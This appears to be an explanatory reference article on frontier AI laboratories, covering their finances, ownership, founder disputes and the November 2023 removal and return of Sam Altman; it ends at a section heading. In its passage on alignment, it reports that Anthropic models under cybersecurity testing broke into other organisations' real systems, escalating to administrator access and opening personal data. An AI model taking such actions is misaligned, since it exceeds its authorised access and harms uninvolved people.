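# Leadership conflicts, commercial incentives and safety culture at frontier AI laboratories

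## The companies and the problem they set themselves

Frontier laboratories are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best known. Its main Western competitors are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The founders of several of these companies thought that sufficiently advanced AI could do enormous harm, possibly even causing human extinction. They went into the business partly for that reason, expecting to handle the technology more carefully than whoever else would get there first. The same companies now compete for customers, researchers, computer chips and investors' money. Most of the quarrels over who runs them and how fast they should move come from the combination of this competition and the founders' fears about AI.

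### What a frontier laboratory does

The companies' main product is a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text or images and produces a response. Developers train it by setting its billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months through a large share of the public internet, along with books and computer code. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the predictions would have been slightly better. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies, and programming or mathematics tasks where a computer can check the result. Staff test the resulting model for useful and dangerous abilities, and the company sells access to it.

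Developers shape a model's behaviour indirectly rather than writing it line by line. They find out how it behaves by testing it, so cutting testing short is a serious matter.

Frontier models are expensive to build and run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said a year later that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. The companies also pay for failed experiments, staff and the computers that serve customers. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public, describes its computing commitments. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at $750 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a newsletter writer who follows the industry, puts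 them at roughly $800 billion. This money has not yet been spent, but some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the lower estimate equals about eleven years of revenue.

### Who owns the main developers

Sums like these come from outside investors or a rich parent company, and in 2026 the stock market became a much larger source of them. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised roughly $81 billion, and the shares ended the day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Reports of the whole company's value at that point differ widely. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) gives the Associated Press figure of $1.75 trillion, while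 *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) and *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) give about $1.3 trillion. At $97 a share, those totals imply roughly 18 billion and 13 billion shares, so the reporters may have counted different things, for instance by including or excluding shares that the company has promised but not yet issued.

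xAI reached the market by another route. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026 and listed in June, at an initial valuation that Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, gives as $1.77 trillion. OpenAI is still private. Altman called the autumn of 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and had lowered its private fundraising target to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

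| Company | Origin | Owner or controller, December 2026 | Present position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business; investors, including Microsoft, and employees hold most of the shares | Makes ChatGPT; private, seeking money at a $1.25 trillion valuation |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public shareholders, founders, staff and earlier investors | Makes Claude; on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
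| Google DeepMind | DeepMind 2010; merger with Google Brain 2023 | Alphabet, Google's listed parent, which has owned DeepMind since 2014 | Makes Gemini; Google builds it into search and other products |
| xAI | 2023 | SpaceX | Makes Grok; on the stock market through SpaceX since June 2026 |
| Meta | 2004, as Facebook; AI research laboratory 2013 | Public shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Builds its models into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |

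Of the five, only OpenAI has no stock-market shareholders, either directly or through a parent. Shareholders do not always have much say. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* noted that Anthropic had warned investors that its governance may make it hard for them to replace directors. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have legal structures meant to protect a mission as well as profit.

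### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Such a system could do a tax accountant's job, learn a patent lawyer's as well as a new graduate would, and learn most other office jobs in the same way, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Companies and contracts define AGI differently, so people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The technology news site The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits.

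Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Anthropic gave an awkward example in its prospectus: during cybersecurity evaluations, four of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems belonging to other organisations. In one case, Mills reported, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. If that is right, the models were doing roughly what they had been told to do, but on systems nobody meant them to access. This could be considered a failure of alignment or a badly secured test.

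An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because the world recovered. An engineered disease that killed everyone would be one, as would a future in which AI systems, or a small group of people commanding them, took permanent control, even if everyone else lived in reasonable comfort.

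Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety conflicts with speed or cost. Suppose that two days before an announced launch, a tester finds that the new model gave usable advice on growing a dangerous virus in one trial out of forty. Her manager could postpone the launch, ask for the trials to be rerun in the hope of a better result, or thank her and go ahead with the launch. The company probably has a written rule for this, but its safety culture shows in what the manager does and in whether the tester hesitated to report the result.

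### The founders' dilemma

Several founders of AI laboratories saw the technology as dangerous from early on. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email later made public in court filings, he told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI opened in December 2015. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to build a company that, in Huamani's account, would more clearly put safety first. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and incorporated xAI.

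Meta is an exception to this pattern. It was already an established social media business when it began working on AI, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, publicly dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction.

The reasoning behind the other companies is that somebody will build advanced AI, because the rewards are large and many groups are capable of trying. On this view, it matters who does so first, since the leader decides how much testing comes before release and has the most influence with governments. Research on making the strongest models safe also requires access to those models, which mostly means working at a lab that builds them. Those who take the danger seriously should therefore be among the leading developers. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, includes this idea in its stated purpose. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests against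 the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

If advanced AI will be built anyway, the argument for joining the race is hard to dismiss. A cautious researcher who stays out delays the technology very little and leaves the decisions to less cautious people. But the premise is partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI was founded in response to Google, and Anthropic was founded by people dissatisfied with OpenAI, and each new company gave the existing ones another competitor. Nobody can directly measure how much the cautious founders sped up development, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The argument can also be used by anyone who believes they are more responsible than their competitors, as most people who start a company do.

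It also assumes that careful people will remain careful once their success depends on being ahead. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures to match. On the day of the listing, Amodei called the conflict between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared AI development, now that models help to build their successors, to a car that used to do 60 miles an hour and can suddenly do 200. He said Anthropic would drive at perhaps 90 and spend the rest of the gain on building the model properly. That would be real restraint relative to what the car could do, but still 50% faster than before. Huamani set this remark beside a finding by the nonprofit Model Evaluation and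 Threat Research that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### Three questions that people run together

Debates about these companies tend to mix up whether their leaders are honest, whether their work is safe and whether the technology itself is dangerous. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

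Questions of honesty concern what particular people knew, said and did. Emails, contracts, sworn testimony and board minutes can help answer them, and a court can sometimes settle them. The usual method is to compare statements. At the Nasdaq opening, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that the company would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The two may be compatible, since waiting for confidence in its own model commits a company to less than holding back the frontier does. Deciding whether they are requires the exact wording and dates. A financial interest is a reason to look closely, but does not by itself prove dishonesty. By Huamani's figures, Amodei's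 fortune rose from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion with the listing. He and his co-founders have voluntarily pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

Judging whether a company works safely requires evidence about the organisation, such as test results, incident reports, staffing, and the time allowed between the last evaluation and the release. Sincere executives can still run a careless company if deadlines are short enough. Anthropic's disclosure of the break-ins by its models, for example, suggests openness, but the break-ins also count against its precautions, because models under test were able to reach strangers' computers.

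Neither kind of evidence helps much in judging whether AI could end humanity. That depends on how capable future systems become, what they end up pursuing and whether people could correct them in time. Experiments on present models, technical arguments and forecasts help somewhat, but there are no past cases from which to estimate the odds. Insiders' statements are limited evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and said that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Amodei answered with an essay proposing an industry-wide slowdown. The exchange shows that well-informed people are frightened, but they could be overestimating or underestimating the likelihood of disaster.

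The prospectus shows how easily one document can be used for all three purposes. By Mills's count, its section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and it includes the warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Huamani reported that some readers take this as transparency, while critics see a company advertising a danger and offering itself as the answer. Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. Securities law requires companies to list what might go wrong, and leaving something out invites lawsuits, so whichever reading is correct, the warning is weak evidence about extinction, though better evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to tell investors.

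The questions are connected in one way. Outsiders learn about most tests and incidents from the companies themselves, so a leader's record of candour affects how much anyone can rely on a reassuring safety report.

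## How disputes among founders produced rival laboratories

People who think AI will be dangerous in the wrong hands have a strong reason to fight over who controls it. Twice at OpenAI, leaders disagreed about this and could not settle the matter inside the company, and some of them left and eventually started a competitor. An earlier dispute between DeepMind and Google fits this pattern less well, because DeepMind's founders did not leave in protest to start a rival. But fear of what Google might do with DeepMind was one of the main reasons OpenAI was founded.

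### DeepMind's bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, but they tried to keep Google from controlling what the company might build. According to 9to5Google's summary of a report in The Economist's magazine 1843, a person familiar with the deal said the two sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board, but all three founders were rumoured to be members. If so, the agreement guarded against a careless owner and also kept the founders in charge of their invention.

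The contract did little to settle who would run DeepMind in the meantime. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted products in return, while the founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy. One of their proposals was to give DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure, on the grounds that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google rejected the request for more autonomy and ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson that The Verge Today summarised. Two years later, under pressure from ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

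In August 2026, Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* described workers' sense that power over DeepMind was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned, says he tried and failed to stop Google from agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* treats that agreement as a breach of a condition on which Hassabis sold DeepMind.

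Suleyman moved to a policy job at Google in 2019 and co-founded a chatbot company, Inflection AI, in 2022. OpenAI, the more important competitor, came from outside DeepMind. Musk told the court in 2026 that OpenAI would not exist if Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had not called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who cares more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* noted that Musk had often told this story. The plan for the new laboratory that Altman sent Musk in November 2015 required the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. This rule was much like DeepMind's solution and also depended on the board's members agreeing with one another.

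### Musk's bid for control of OpenAI

OpenAI opened as a nonprofit, although Musk had told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better. The choice of structure became urgent in 2017. That July, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that the laboratory needed to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for AGI might eventually cost up to $10 billion. Musk was the largest donor, but he gave only about $38 million in all. After a meeting the same month, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that Musk now doubted whether a nonprofit was still the right form, and that Sutskever and Brockman himself agreed.

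So the founders broadly accepted that they needed a business. They disagreed about who would own it. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails and messages in response to Musk's lawsuit, and they allow a fairly close reconstruction of the negotiations that September:

- On 4 September, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%.
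- About a week later Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and the other three founders hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. On a board of sixteen, he expected to have about 25% of the influence.
- On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose, on Musk's instructions according to OpenAI.
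- On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever Musk currently intended.

An important question was whether Musk's control would really have been temporary. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also recalled that when the others asked Musk what would happen if he died, Musk said that perhaps control should pass to his children. Sutskever argued in his email that since Musk worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

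Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said the others could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would not fund them until they firmly committed to stay. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. OpenAI said in March 2024, in its first public account of the dispute, that Musk withheld money during the negotiations and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

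The two sides tried again that autumn. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to quit for a time, to sign a non-solicitation agreement (which normally stops people who leave from recruiting former colleagues), and to give him two more board seats. Brockman and Sutskever worried that Musk would remain free to start a competitor. Brockman considered the offer in his private journal. The journal became some of the most disputed evidence at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, which the jury found he had brought too late. On 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a business three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

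Musk's lawyers presented the entries as evidence of a concealed plan. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts and argued that Brockman was explaining to himself why he could not honestly accept Musk's terms, which he and Sutskever never accepted. The longer text supports OpenAI on this point, since Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break. It is less helpful to OpenAI where Brockman predicts that Musk would be able to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company without him. OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff knew of this preference. OpenAI created a for-profit arm without Musk in March 2019, though by then he had resigned, and the company says he repeatedly turned down offers of shares in it.

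Musk also wanted to combine OpenAI with Tesla, his car company. According to OpenAI's timeline, he predicted in January 2018 that OpenAI would certainly fail unless the two merged. But in the email OpenAI printed as evidence, he only suggested a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or both. Other exhibits support the timeline's claim. In one that OpenAI's lawyer read to the court, Musk called Tesla the only path to a counterweight to Google, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom. Brockman testified that he disliked the idea because Musk meant to do the research in secret and because Tesla was an ordinary company with a different mission.

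Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. He did not start xAI until March 2023, five years later.

### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei knew Brockman before either of them worked at OpenAI. In 2016 Amodei shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela, who had met Brockman at the payments company Stripe, and Brockman often visited. Brockman had already tried and failed to recruit Amodei for the founding team, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that To Vima republished. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and came to lead its safety work.

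After Musk left, Amodei and some other researchers grew unhappy with how Brockman and Sutskever managed. Altman assured some of them that Brockman would have less authority. The researchers did not know that he had also told Brockman and Sutskever he would step down as chief executive if both asked him to. All three men confirm the arrangement. Brockman calls it informal and says Altman offered it, while Altman says he took the job only because the others asked him to.

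Amodei kept detailed private notes during these years, and colleagues later passed them around Silicon Valley with related emails and memos. His most specific complaint concerned OpenAI's charter, which he says he began drafting in early 2018. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. This clause was meant to prevent a last-minute race in which both sides skip precautions. When OpenAI negotiated a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed.

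In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He considered this a betrayal of most of the charter. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud, and Amodei had to get another colleague to confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this. The provision would have given a commercial partner a veto over a merger, the most complete form of help OpenAI could have offered under the charter. The charter's promise would not necessarily have been empty, because OpenAI could still have stopped competing and shared its research without merging.

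Relations then got worse. Amodei's notes describe a meeting, months later, at which Altman told him and Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying it, and Altman then denied making the claim. Hvylya's *Shouting matches and power plays*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives a similar account in which the alleged plot was to have colleagues send the board negative feedback about Altman. Altman says he remembers it somewhat differently, and that he accused the siblings only of "political behavior".

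According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, Amodei would stay at OpenAI only if he reported directly to the board and never worked with Brockman again. OpenAI refused both conditions. It announced his departure on 29 December 2020 (OpenAI, 2020), and he and his co-founders started Anthropic in 2021. Altman publicly wished them well and said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come" (quoted in the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*).

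Former OpenAI leaders founded two more laboratories after the company's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, left in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence the next month. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025.

### Safety or power

The founders may have split because they disagreed about safety, or because they wanted power and safety was a respectable reason to ask for it. These motives are hard to separate, because someone who believes that whoever controls AGI will decide humanity's future can sincerely regard their own control as a safety measure. What the founders were willing to give up is probably better evidence of their motives than their stated fears.

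Musk's case looks more like a contest for power. He had long feared AI and spent his own money on that concern, but his emails from September 2017 concern shares and board seats far more than precautions. Accounts of his farewell meeting also suggest that safety was not his priority. Josh Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, testified that Musk wanted to race towards AGI because he feared someone else would misuse it. When Achiam called this unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. Amodei later gave Achiam a trophy for being a "jackass for safety". Brockman recalled Musk saying that he would not work on safety at Tesla because catching up mattered most. Both witnesses have a financial interest in the case, as Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth over $50 million and Brockman's about $30 billion. Musk's own testimony is harder to discount. He agreed that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk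 and that xAI has the same problem, though he maintained that a for-profit arm was acceptable as long as it served the nonprofit.

Sutskever and Brockman, who refused Musk, had mixed motives too, and they admitted it in the "Honest Thoughts" email. They offered to give up shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, and they sent the email knowing that they might lose their biggest donor. This supports the view that they were concerned about safety. But they also said that the prospect of making money within two or three years had stopped them from pressing the question of control sooner. In an August 2017 journal entry that Musk's lawyer read out in court, Brockman described a chance to "get out from Elon" and wrote about what would take him to a billion dollars. He testified that he had wanted fair compensation. In the email, he and Sutskever also asked Altman why the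 title of chief executive mattered so much to him, when his stated reasons kept changing. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* noted that Altman got the job after this struggle.

Safety is the best-documented motive for the Anthropic split. Amodei's first demand was to keep a clause that might have required OpenAI to abandon the race, an odd thing to fight for if he mainly wanted to win it. His conditions for staying are more ambiguous. Reporting to the board could have protected safety work from commercial pressure, but it would also have freed him from Altman's authority. His refusal to work with Brockman was at least partly personal. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports that Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, who wrote the Wall Street Journal investigation, found plenty of evidence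 that safety drove the break, along with personal slights and power struggles. Much of the detail comes from Amodei's own notes, and he now runs a competitor to OpenAI. The Microsoft contract could confirm whether the merger veto existed, but not what Altman knew about it or said when Amodei confronted him.

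## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were giving up their seats. OpenAI's founders had counted on a board to restrain whoever ran the company, but the directors could not make the dismissal last, even though they had enough votes and acted within their legal powers.

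### Who sat on the board

The board governed OpenAI, Inc., the charity at the top of the organisation, and through it the business that sold ChatGPT. This nonprofit control allowed the directors to put the charity's mission above profit, mainly by using their power to hire and fire the chief executive. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's lawyers in 2026, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no vote.

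OpenAI's board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, ran the company together, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere and held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. If Sutskever sided with these three, the four could outvote Altman and Brockman.

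Sutskever gave his account in a sworn deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces long extracts. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it unfeasible while most of the board was friendly with him. Several directors then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons, which ended that majority.

### The memos

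In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever told the three independent directors about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the directors a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He sent the documents as disappearing messages because he feared leaks. He did not show them to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

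Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, supplied most or all of the screenshots and many of the stories. One story was that Altman had misreported a colleague's view on whether a new model needed a safety review. Another was that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demand, years earlier, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever also included an episode from his own experience, in which he said Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever admitted in the deposition that he had not checked Murati's information with the other people involved.

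Murati had already complained to Altman. In a document dated 30 September 2022, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her rather than let her hear about them from others. Field (2026) quotes the document at length in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The document describes a badly managed company whose chief executive went around his managers, and contains little about the board.

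The directors had their own grievances, including launches they say Altman did not tell them about. In a 2024 interview, Toner said Altman had also lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper, published in October 2023, that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him at the time. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her account and noted that OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment.

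### From Friday to Wednesday

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever invited him to a video call and read him a short statement. According to courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026), Altman testified that the directors would not explain what they meant by a lack of candour. He said he told them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop it.

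In the announcement published by OpenAI (2023), the board explained the removal in one sentence, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The directors were following legal advice in saying no more. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company under Murati, but he resigned the same day.

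Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had only moments' notice of the removal. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported that in his 2026 testimony he called D'Angelo's and the other directors' handling of the matter "amateur city". He also said he could not get specific reasons from them when he asked. Within hours of the removal, Thrive Capital, an investment firm, suspended a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Thrive suggested that the deal would go ahead only if Altman returned. Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile", with lawyers working in a room beside his bedroom.

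On Saturday, by Sutskever's account, Toner told the other directors on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. Dario and Daniela Amodei then joined a call with the board and expressed enthusiasm but also raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more open to it. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that Toner disputes this account.

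Negotiations over Altman's return continued through Sunday. The board issued a statement that day standing by its decision and saying that his "lack of transparency" had undermined its supervision of the company. Murati refused to sign it. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and the next morning. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she answered "Directionally very bad" and told him the board wanted a new chief executive that night. The directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Altman wrote that he was still willing to "just walk away" if it would help.

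By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board reversed its decision. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed three days after reading Altman the notice of his dismissal. Some employees who hesitated received pleading calls and messages from colleagues, so probably not everyone who signed had independently decided to leave.

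The two sides spent Tuesday settling who would sit on the new board. Altman asked Microsoft's executives for their views. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the exchange, which the court later released. Nadella objected to two possible directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked whether the executives could accept the choice too.

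Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. On Wednesday morning, less than five days after the dismissal, Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman was back in charge and facing an internal investigation.

### What each side could threaten

The board's opponents had no formal right to reverse its decision. They could, however, refuse to provide things that OpenAI needed.

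| Party | What it could do | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Dismiss and appoint chief executives, and refuse to resign | They needed staff willing to work for their choice |
| Altman | Come back, or lead a rival team at Microsoft | He had no vote once the board removed him |
| Employees | Resign together | The threat depended on large numbers and on having somewhere to go |
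| Microsoft | Hire the staff; it also supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology | It had no seat on the board |
| Thrive | Withhold the money for employees' shares | It had no say over who ran OpenAI |
| Murati | Tell staff why she had criticised Altman, or stay silent | The board could replace her, and did |

These threats strengthened one another. A researcher who resigned alone would have given up a well-paid job and perhaps a large share sale. Microsoft's offer made leaving much safer, and Thrive's condition gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. Money may not have been their motive, though, since many liked Altman and almost none had heard a reason for firing him that would justify wrecking the company.

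Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that Microsoft had wanted to stabilise OpenAI, and that OpenAI's board had been free to ignore his suggestions about new directors. The board did have that legal freedom, but Microsoft's position was unusually strong for a company with no vote. It had a lot to protect, since its president had projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion in a January 2023 memo, as GeekWire reported from the trial. It also had less to fear from OpenAI's collapse than the other investors, because it could have continued the work itself. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella about his old remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", he said he had been talking about technology, and that Microsoft's position would not disappear if OpenAI imploded.

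Murati's influence was less obvious. She had supplied much of the case against Altman, and the staff now looked to her. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate, and did not see that her own support would make it look so. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." The board wanted Murati's help in providing the justification she expected from it, and employees received no proper justification from either.

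### What they said under oath

Most of those involved testified in Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026, in person or on video. None of the critics withdrew the charge against Altman, although two of them had signed the letter asking for his return.

Sutskever confirmed what he had written in the memo. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence for about a year. This goes a little further than his deposition, in which he said he had been considering the removal for that long and compiled the screenshots when the directors asked. On the stand he called the dismissal a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, and said he had changed sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), he still held a stake in the company that he valued at about $7 billion. The stake gives him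 a reason to protect OpenAI, which makes his continued criticism of its chief executive somewhat more credible.

Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. She still wanted him to remain because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. She also said the board had not followed a process people could trust.

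Toner said no single event had caused the board to dismiss Altman. In testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), she described a "pattern of behavior" that involved his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors "had real doubts" that they could trust what he told them, and that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. She thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the board informed.

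Altman told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy business person" and said of the directors, "I was not trying to deceive the board." Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco report in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’* that he put the conflict down to misunderstandings and called his removal an "incredible betrayal". The Daily Journal reported that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie. In response to a more specific complaint, that he had not been open about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, he testified that he had held the position temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from the fund.

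### The WilmerHale review

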